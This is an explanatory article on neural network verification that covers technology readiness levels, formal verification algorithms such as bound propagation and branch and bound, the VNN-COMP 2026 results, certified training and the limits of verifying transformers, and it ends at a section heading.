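# How ready neural network verification techniques are for use, and how maturity and cost decide when projects adopt them

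## What does it mean for a verification technique to be ready for a project?

Neural network verification is the work of checking that a trained neural network behaves as it should. Most of the demand comes from fields where a wrong output can hurt someone, such as aviation, driving and medicine. The techniques range from mathematical proof through testing and statistics to monitoring a network while it runs. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) wrote an early guide to the subject, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, for two NASA research centres. Most of the techniques are still research tools, so an engineer who picks one needs to know whether an ordinary project team could use it to a deadline and then defend the result to whoever approves the product. Engineers call this readiness, or maturity.

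### Networks and properties

The usual starting point for verification is a trained feedforward network. It is a function f that turns a list of numbers x (sensor readings, say, or the brightness of each pixel) into another list of numbers f(x). The calculation runs through a series of layers without looping back. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise outputs the input unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For layer i, with weights W_i and constants b_i, the rule is

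h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i), starting from h_0 = x,

and the last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Training sets the weights. Once training ends they stay fixed, and f is an ordinary function that gives the same output every time for the same input. The difficulty lies in the number of its pieces. Each ReLU is either stuck at zero or passing its input through, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n combinations, and each combination can give a different linear formula.

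A property is a precise statement about this function, and its standard form is "for every x in the input set, f(x) lies in the output set." For example, a network might label road signs by giving each label a score, and correctly label one photograph as a stop sign. The input set could contain every image in which no pixel differs from that photograph by more than a small amount ε, and the output set could contain every list of scores in which "stop" is highest. If the property holds, no change within ε alters the decision. This property is called local robustness because it covers only images close to one photograph, so every other photograph needs its own proof.

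A toy network shows why people want proofs. It has one input x, two hidden units ReLU(2x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x), and an output f(x) equal to their sum. Suppose f(x) must not exceed 0.9 for any x between 0 and 1. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 all pass, but the property is false because f(0.95) = 0.95. An input like 0.95, which meets the property's conditions but violates its conclusion, is called a counterexample.

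Raising the limit from 0.9 to 1 makes the property true. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property or to find a counterexample. A fast method bounds each hidden unit separately. Both units stay between 0 and 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier has to report "unknown". A more thorough method splits the problem at x = 0.5. Below that point f(x) is 1 − x, and above it f(x) is x. Neither formula exceeds 1 on its part of the input range, which proves the property.

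A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Both methods above are sound, but only the one that splits into cases is complete. That method can take a very long time, because the number of cases can double with every ReLU.

### Verification and validation

NASA's systems engineering rules (2023) define verification of a product as proof that it complies with its requirements, and validation as proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose for the people who need it. Proving that the road-sign network is robust to changes of one per cent in every pixel is verification. Validation has to establish whether such changes have much to do with mud, dusk or a sticker on the sign, because further robustness proofs cannot show this.

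NASA counts test, analysis, demonstration and inspection as ways to verify a product, but neural network researchers often use the word only for mathematical proof. Below, "verification" has the broader sense, and "formal verification" means proof.

### The nine readiness levels

The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the readiness scale to a seven-level version that a NASA researcher devised in 1974. Formal definitions followed in 1989. The scale now has nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), and NASA describes each one separately for hardware and software. Each level also has criteria for the evidence a technology must have, which NASA's summary table, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, labels "exit criteria". For software, the levels are roughly as follows.

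| Level | State of the software | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research into the basic properties of an architecture and its mathematics | Peer-reviewed account of the research |
| 2 | A practical use in view but still speculative; basic principles in code; experiments on synthetic data | Written description of the use, covering feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Limited functions in separate components, enough to check critical properties and predictions | Documented results that bear out predictions of key parameters |
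| 4 | Critical components working together in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Software complete from end to end, connected to existing systems or simulations, working in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions; a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | Prototype working on realistic problems at full scale; partial integration; limited documentation | Test results that agree with predictions |
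| 7 | Prototype with all key functions, well integrated, working in the operational environment; most bugs gone | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Final, thoroughly debugged software; complete user, training and maintenance documents; verification and validation complete | Test results that confirm predictions |
| 9 | The same, with a record of successful operation and continuing support | Documented results from operation |

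Levels 4 to 8 all require much the same evidence, a test report that agrees with the predictions. They differ in where the test took place and how much of the finished system it included. Documentation is still limited at level 7 and complete only at level 8, and a team to maintain the software is required only at level 9. University groups get little credit for writing manuals or answering support requests, which probably helps explain why a good research tool can stay in the middle of the scale for years.

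### The scale applied to a verifier

NASA developed its scale for spacecraft, and the examples include telescopes, rocket stages and rovers. Applying it to a verification technique requires deciding what counts as the operational environment. For a verifier, that environment is a real project, with engineers who did not write the tool, a network designed for reasons other than ease of proof, a delivery date, and an authority that will want to know why it should believe the result. The "relevant environment" of levels 5 and 6 is then a faithful imitation of such a project. For example, the tool's developers might work on the network and requirements of a real product, but outside the product's schedule.

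At level 3, a verifier is a prototype that its developers run on small networks they chose themselves. They may have entered the properties by hand and converted the networks with a script that works only for those networks. To complete the level, they need a documented experiment showing that the method behaves as their analysis predicted, for example that it proves a certain class of property and that its running time grows with network size about as fast as they expected.

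Level 6 requires much more, starting with a network that a product would really use, at full size and not simplified to suit the tool. The properties must come from the product's requirements. The verifier must read the files that the training software writes, and at least some of its results must go into the records where the project tracks its requirements and tests. The tool's developers may still be helping the engineers use it, since level 6 allows limited documentation, and no approval depends on the results yet. Level 6 is also the lowest level at which GAO would normally let a technology enter product development, though it prefers level 7.

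At level 9, engineers with no connection to the developers have used the verifier on a product, on that product's schedule. The authority accepted its output as part of the evidence, and the product went into service. Somebody maintains the tool, fixes bugs and tells users which past results a bug affects. The exit evidence is the record of those projects. Level 8 requires completed verification and validation, which for a verifier means verifying that the tool itself is sound and validating that it settles questions that projects have.

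However, a record of operation means less for a verifier than for a rocket, because a rocket's failures are usually obvious. When a verifier wrongly reports that a property is proven, the mistake stays hidden until an input that violates the property turns up in service, which may take years or never happen. Years of untroubled use are therefore good evidence that engineers can work with the tool, but much weaker evidence that it is sound.

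### The network has a readiness level of its own

The readiness level here describes the verification technique. The network being checked has its own level, which can be much higher or lower. For example, a team can apply a long-used verifier to a newly trained network, and a network can run in a product for years after only ordinary testing. A claim such as "neural network verification is at level 4" therefore means little until the speaker names the technique and the use.

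In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to the network, together with its data and surrounding software. They considered NASA's full process excessive for most machine learning, and the field's habit of fast iteration too careless. Their version has ten levels, starting at 0 with ideas and mathematics. At level 1, the team runs experiments on sample data and can use rough code. At level 2, the team moves to simulated test environments and writes a formal requirements document with steps for verification and validation. The team brings the code to prototype quality at level 3, and tries the method on real data for a possible application at level 4.

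At level 5, the model becomes a working capability inside a larger process, and researchers hand it over to a product team. Lavin and colleagues say that organisations often skip this step by mistake and that managers struggle to fund it, which is why it is nicknamed "the valley of death". The team brings the code up to product quality at level 6, integrates it into existing production systems at level 7, demonstrates the system in its final form at level 8, and deploys it with continuous monitoring at level 9. Each level ends in a review. Only the head of the research team reviews the work at level 0, but by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product.

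This scheme includes checking techniques among the steps a network goes through as it matures. At level 6 the team collects adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to provoke an error) to check local robustness. At level 7 it runs metamorphic tests, which compare the outputs for related inputs, and at level 9 it monitors the incoming data for shifts. None of the level definitions requires a formal proof, so a network could reach the top of the scale without formal verification. The scale by itself therefore gives a project no reason to adopt a formal verifier.

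They support the scheme with practical experience and a set of worked cases. The rule that matters most for verification, which they took from conventional systems engineering, is that a system's readiness level is the lowest level among its parts. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* has the same rule (one element at level 2 puts the whole system at level 2) and adds that if nobody has yet integrated a unit's parts, the unit is less ready than any of them.

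A verification process is about as ready as its least ready part, and the verifier is only one part. Someone has to turn a written requirement into a property, a converter has to translate the network into the verifier's format, and someone has to interpret the output for the safety case. If the converter is an untested script written by one doctoral student, the whole process is about as ready as that script, even if the verifier itself is well developed.

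It is less obvious whether the rule also ties the network's level to the verifier's. The verifier does not fly with the aircraft, so strictly speaking it is not part of the system. But software cannot reach NASA's level 8 until its verification and validation are complete. If the only technique that can check an essential property is at level 4, the network cannot reach level 8 until the technique matures or the project finds another way to show that the property holds.

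Under another rule from Lavin and colleagues, any change to a component of a deployed version sends it back to level 7 or earlier. Retraining is such a change. It alters the weights, and therefore the function f, so the old proofs apply only to the old weights. A technique that needs six weeks of specialist work per network may be usable for a network that a team trains once, but it would be impractical for one that the team retrains every month.

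### What a readiness level leaves out

A readiness level holds only for a stated use. NASA applies this strictly to heritage systems, its term for proven equipment that a project wants to reuse. If the architecture and the environment have changed, the equipment drops from level 9 to level 5, at least at first. Further analysis may raise it to 6 or 7 if the new setting is close to the old one. A verifier with a good record on small control networks would drop in the same way when a project first applied it to a large vision network, or submitted its output to an authority that had never seen it before.

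A neural network's readiness level is also close to meaningless without the conditions attached to it. For example, Lavin and colleagues print a sample record card that puts a tool for examining brain tissue at level 4. The card assumes that all images come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, and it notes that a change of imaging source means retraining the full model and that nobody has validated the tool for other disease areas.

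Levels also go out of date. Experts consulted by GAO said a rating is useful for one to six months, depending on the technology and how fast it changes. GAO also describes optimism as pervasive in acquisition programmes, especially among contractors before an award, and recommends that an independent team do the rating. Research groups that rate their own verifiers are similarly tempted to be optimistic.

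The wording of the levels is also open to interpretation. GAO warns that "relevant environment" and "operational environment" mean different things to different organisations, and NASA accepts that judgement calls remain even after everyone has agreed on definitions. NASA's own documents also differ slightly. The summary table's title for level 6 refers to a demonstration in an operational environment, while the governing rules, which take precedence in any conflict, require only a relevant one. The 2005 wording in the National Academies' *Definition of Technology Readiness Levels* places experiments with full-scale problems at level 4, which would overrate many research tools. An archived edition of NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* acknowledges that information system technologies, among others, need more precise categories than the basic nine.

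The readiness levels given for techniques below are therefore judgements, unless the sentence names a source. They are based on comparing the published evidence with NASA's 2023 descriptions of the levels for software, taking a real project as the operational environment. Another assessor could reasonably choose one level higher or lower.

A readiness level records what a technology has already done, but not how hard or expensive the next level will be, which is the omission that matters most to a project manager. Two verifiers can both be at readiness level 5 when one needs little more than a manual and a maintainer to advance, and the other needs an algorithm that nobody has found yet. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not judge whether a programme can meet its cost or schedule. Engineers use other measures for the work that remains. NASA pairs the readiness level with the Advancement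 Degree of Difficulty, which sets out the activities needed to mature a technology, what they cost, how long they take, and how likely it is that they cannot be done. A simpler scale, the Research and Development Degree of Difficulty, grades how hard a technology will be to mature from 1 (easiest) to 5 (very difficult).

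## What can formal verifiers prove about a network today?

The best formal verifiers combine the quick bounds and the slower case splitting from the toy example above. How much they can prove often depends more on how many of the network's ReLUs can switch state within the input set than on the network's size.

A slightly larger network shows how the main algorithms differ. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and its output is

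y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. This property is true, because y never exceeds 2, but the faster methods cannot prove it.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the weighted sums lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r. Here W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases, and |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The verifier applies ReLU to both ends of each interval and moves on to the next layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

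In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU each lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 4. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. x1 + x2 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and x1 − x2 only when x2 = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once, but the intervals don't capture this dependence on the same x2. The bounds get looser with every layer, and on a deep network with ordinary training the final intervals are usually useless.

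### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation carries formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line joining its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the range of z and needs no approximation. Researchers call such a ReLU stable, and call it unstable if z can be positive or negative. All the method's error comes from unstable ReLUs.

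In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel because the formulas preserve the shared dependence on x2, which the intervals discard. The bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5, so the verifier must again report "unknown".

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until the formula contains only the inputs. This calculation is the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led by the University of Illinois. The team describes it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The tool also adjusts the slopes α by gradient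 ascent to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but never unsound.

Other tools carry geometric shapes forward through the layers, an approach called abstract interpretation. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the rule that the shape after each layer must contain the layer's true output for every point in the shape before it. A common shape is the zonotope, a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without error, but each unstable ReLU adds a little error. In the example, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so y lies between x1 and x1 + 2, and the upper bound is 3 again. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses star sets, which also allow linear constraints on the coefficients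 and can therefore track a network's outputs exactly if the verifier splits the sets at each unstable ReLU.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to prove the property, a verifier can split the problem in two and bound each half separately. On ReLU networks, it usually splits on the sign of one unstable ReLU's input. That ReLU is linear in each half, so approximating it no longer adds error. The verifier drops any half whose bound proves the property and splits the others again, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample.

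In the example, the first split is on the sign of x1 + x2.

- If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, the first ReLU gives 0. Relaxing the second gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this half needs no further work.
- If x1 + x2 is positive, the first ReLU passes its input through, and y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This can reach 3, so the verifier splits again, on the sign of x1 − x2. If that is positive too, y = 2x1, which is at most 2. If it is negative or zero, y = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2.

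The bound is now 2 in every case, which proves the property. Two ReLUs have four sign combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because the relaxation proved one half of the first split without splitting it again. On a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, whether the proof finishes depends on settling cases early like this.

Much of the engineering in a modern verifier goes into this loop. The tool has to choose which ReLU to split on, since a good choice can settle large parts of the problem early. It also has to use the information each split provides. Where z is known to be positive, adding βz to an upper bound leaves it valid for any β that is not negative, so the verifier can search for the β that gives the lowest maximum. This is the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once, and on networks with only a few inputs, splitting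 the input ranges instead of the ReLUs often works better. Most tools also begin with a quick search for a counterexample, following the network's gradients, to avoid spending time trying to prove a false property.

### Exact encodings for constraint solvers

Another approach is to write the whole network as a set of constraints and leave the search to a general solver. For a mixed-integer solver, each unstable ReLU y = ReLU(z) gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

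y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 the four inequalities force y = z, and with δ = 0 they force y = 0. The verifier then adds the negation of the property (in the example, that the output exceeds 2.5) and runs the solver to look for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists the property holds. If the switches may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities reduce to the relaxation above, with the same upper line. The mixed-integer encoding is therefore the linear relaxation plus the requirement that every ReLU be fully on or fully off. Solvers enforce that requirement by branching, so in practice they work much like a branch-and-bound verifier, though they are general-purpose software.

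Marabou treats each query as a constraint satisfaction problem. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it in third place that year. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a contradiction, it records the states responsible and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. alpha-beta-CROWN calls a mixed-integer solver only for smaller networks, after linear relaxation has tightened the bounds l and u for each ReLU.

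### Why the exact problem is hard

No known method verifies every ReLU network quickly, and there is good reason to think none exists. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built Marabou's predecessor Reluplex, proved that deciding whether any input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into them. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore give fast methods for all these problems, including many scheduling and design problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying.

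Someone who claims that a counterexample exists can support the claim with a list of which ReLUs are on. With the list fixed, the network becomes a single linear formula, and linear programming can quickly determine whether some input fits the list and violates the property.

3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be translated into a verification problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to find yes-or-no values for variables that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one unit for each clause. For the example clause, the unit is ReLU(r − p − q), which outputs 1 when the clause is false (p and q are 0 and r is 1) and 0 for every other yes-or-no assignment. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for yes-or-no inputs it equals 1 only when every clause is true. The second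 output is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the sum is zero only when no input is fractional. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve 3-SAT fast.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used an encoding of this kind for one of the competition's problem sets. The set has 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables each, and he knew all the answers in advance. Four of the tools that Ladner and colleagues tested solved all 100. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

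A network is hard to verify mostly because of its unstable ReLUs. Tumlin and colleagues note that the computation needed for exact analysis grows exponentially with their number. ThanhVu Nguyen and Linhan Li of George Mason University use this in Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. This makes a property harder to prove or disprove without changing whether it is true.

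### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, is the best public comparison of neural network verifiers. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits can total at most six hours. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances and an average time limit of about 140 seconds per instance.

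The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and one A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. The other three used a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no GPU. Most engineering teams could rent either machine.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

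| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Properties proven | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
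| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

The two rankings differ partly because the solved counts don't include the penalties for wrong answers, and partly because some tools handle only certain kinds of network. Bright solved more instances than NNV or CORA but ranks below both because it entered only eleven benchmarks.

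Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best performers were again tools that run linear bound propagation on a GPU inside a branch-and-bound loop. The clearest example is alpha-beta-CROWN, which had also won in 2024. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report its 2025 win in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, uses the same combination along with zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver.

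SuperSimple's results give some idea of how much the branching contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and never branches. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, though some of the gap is because it ran without a GPU. Even so, simple tools seem to find faults in a network fairly easily, while proving that there are none takes a sophisticated tool.

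The winner's 94 per cent is not a reliable estimate of a project's own chance of success. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have 128 hidden units each, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 1,080 of those instances. The alpha-beta-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and every team could set its tool's parameters. But several image benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be, because their proposers had removed the instances that plain linear relaxation could already prove.

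### How large the problems are

The oldest of the benchmarks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation.

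Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The first two limit the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The third and fourth forbid "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is straight ahead. The remaining six each require or forbid certain advice in a particular encounter. For example, one requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the others to one network each, which makes 186 instances. These properties cover regions of flight conditions, so they are much broader than local robustness around one recorded encounter.

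Verification is now close to routine for networks of this size. In 2017 the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds on each of the first 46 instances.

The object detector in the competition is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around the things it recognises. Its main body is much smaller than the original's, and its input is reduced to 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition video frame has nearly 770 times as many. Verifiers try to prove that, for any change to the image within the stated limit, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 instances.

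Verifiers have also proved properties of much bigger networks. VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 input values, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most of the ReLUs stable. The size of the input set can matter even more than the size of the network. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, and the best tools solved 99 of 100 instances. However, the example movements in its description are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, which is less than any real robot's camera shakes.

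The tools can handle properties other than local robustness. alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194 properties of networks that help run databases and video streaming, including limits on the prediction error and the requirement that a larger input never produce a smaller output. It also settled 68 of 69 instances about how badly a network's predicted settings for a power grid could violate the grid's physical constraints. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's property language, can express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same one, and all the main benchmarks now come in that format.

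On NASA's technology readiness scale, results like these support about level 5 for the leading verifiers on small and medium-sized ReLU networks. The software works from end to end, reads a standard network format and handles problems modeled on real ones. The competition does not support a higher level because no product's schedule or approval depended on the verifiers' results.

### Certified training

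A project that controls its own training can make the network easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training example. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of the example that a quick search can find. This makes the network harder to fool but often no easier to verify, since the bounds can stay loose. Certified training uses the bounds during training. For each image, it computes interval bounds on the scores over every change within ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error when the correct label gets its lower bound and every other label gets its upper bound. The resulting network has reasonably tight interval bounds and many stable ReLUs.

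The price is accuracy, because tight interval bounds restrict what the network can compute. One compromise, called MTL-IBP, mixes the two kinds of error:

loss = (1 − α) × (error on the worst input found) + α × (error on the interval bounds).

A small α leaves more accuracy and relies on a strong verifier to finish the proofs afterwards. (This α has nothing to do with the slopes in linear relaxation.)

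Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way for the 2026 competition, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves locally robust. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

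| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

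In the first row, the network classified about 84 of every 100 images correctly, and the verifier proved 66 of those robust. The verifier ran out of time on between six and seven more, and the remaining 11 or so must have had counterexamples. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95 per cent right, so a project using this network loses more than ten percentage points of accuracy and still has no proof for a third of the images. At a perturbation of 8/255, which is hard for a person to notice in most photographs, the share proved robust falls to about a third.

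The second row shows how the verifier can limit certified accuracy. The wider network classifies more images correctly but has the lower certified accuracy. If every timeout were a robust image, its share of robust images would be 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the narrower one. It may well be the more robust of the two, but the verifier cannot show it. The 2,994 timeouts across the six networks would take about 35 days of machine time if run one after another, and a team that retrains has to run the verification again. Kaulen argues that better certified training has little practical value if nobody has the resources to establish the guarantees.

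### Transformers and language models

Nearly all language models, and many image models, are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. This is mainly because of attention, the step in which each token (a word or part of a word) draws information from the others. The network computes a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each weight depends on all the scores, so a bound that treats the scores separately is much less precise. Splitting also helps less, because it makes a ReLU exactly linear but only reduces the error on a softmax.

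Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that plain zonotopes cannot approximate softmax precisely. A richer kind of zonotope can, but existing versions need a mixed-integer solver whose running time grows exponentially, so the paper replaces the solver with a faster optimisation method. Several papers from 2026 also address softmax, including *Vertex-Softmax*, which optimises over the softmax exactly, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*.

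The competition's transformer benchmark illustrates the current scale. It uses two image classifiers with two or three layers, three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and about 70,000 parameters. Their proposers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Both classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ε = 1/255, with 100 seconds per image, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, but nobody has confirmed them, and the benchmark contains so few false properties that it is unlikely to expose a wrong answer.

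For text, one way around the problem is to leave the language model out of the proof. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small ReLU network uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for example by deciding whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proof covers only the small network, over a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rephrasings. Such a network could serve as a filter in front of a chatbot. The proof does not show that the numbers for a new rephrasing will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model.

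*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for proving fairness properties of language models when someone swaps words for synonyms. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies a verifier to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It studies the simplified stand-ins that researchers train to explain what a layer is doing, such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the layer's internal values from a few features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff used the verifier to examine how far a stand-in can drift from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms, not to prove anything about GPT-2's answers.

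To turn this into a verification problem, they represented each word's synonyms as points in the space of the model's internal values and filled in the region between them. They then combined the layer and its stand-in into one network that outputs the difference between the two. Using a verifier and binary search, they found the smallest δ for which they could prove that the difference stays below δ. An attack that searched for large differences gave a lower bound, so the true maximum difference lies between the two bounds.

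In the first layer, the verifier could typically prove that the difference was below 1, which is about as much as the synonyms can move the model's own internal values. Results were worse in the later layers, where both limits rose, so the stand-ins are at fault and not only loose bounds. Training the sixth layer's stand-in with verification in mind cut the provable difference by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive the synonyms.

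Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2 model. They therefore built a new region at each layer from the internal values there, instead of carrying the original set of sentences up from the input. The results for the separate layers do not combine into a result about GPT-2 as a whole. This is roughly level 3 on NASA's technology readiness scale, where separate components work well enough to test predictions about them.

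The version of GPT-2 they used has about 124 million parameters, and the largest openly released language models have several thousand times as many. Memory is already a limit because bound propagation normally has to fit on a single GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the calculation over several GPUs, as developers already do when training large models.

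Even with more hardware, someone would still have to define what to prove. For a road sign, the property is that every slightly altered image in a box gets the same correct label. Nobody has yet defined which chatbot inputs count as dangerous requests or which outputs count as safe replies. The synonym regions are a first attempt to define the inputs, but they contain points that match no word and leave out any paraphrase that changes the number of tokens.

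## Can a verifier's answer be trusted?

A mathematical argument shows that interval bounds, linear relaxation and branch and bound never prove a false property. The argument applies to the methods on paper, but engineers use programs, which can have bugs and make rounding errors.

An engineer can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output. A proof is much harder to check, because the verifier may have bounded a million cases on a GPU and usually prints only "unsat", meaning that no counterexample exists.

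### How a sound method gives a wrong answer

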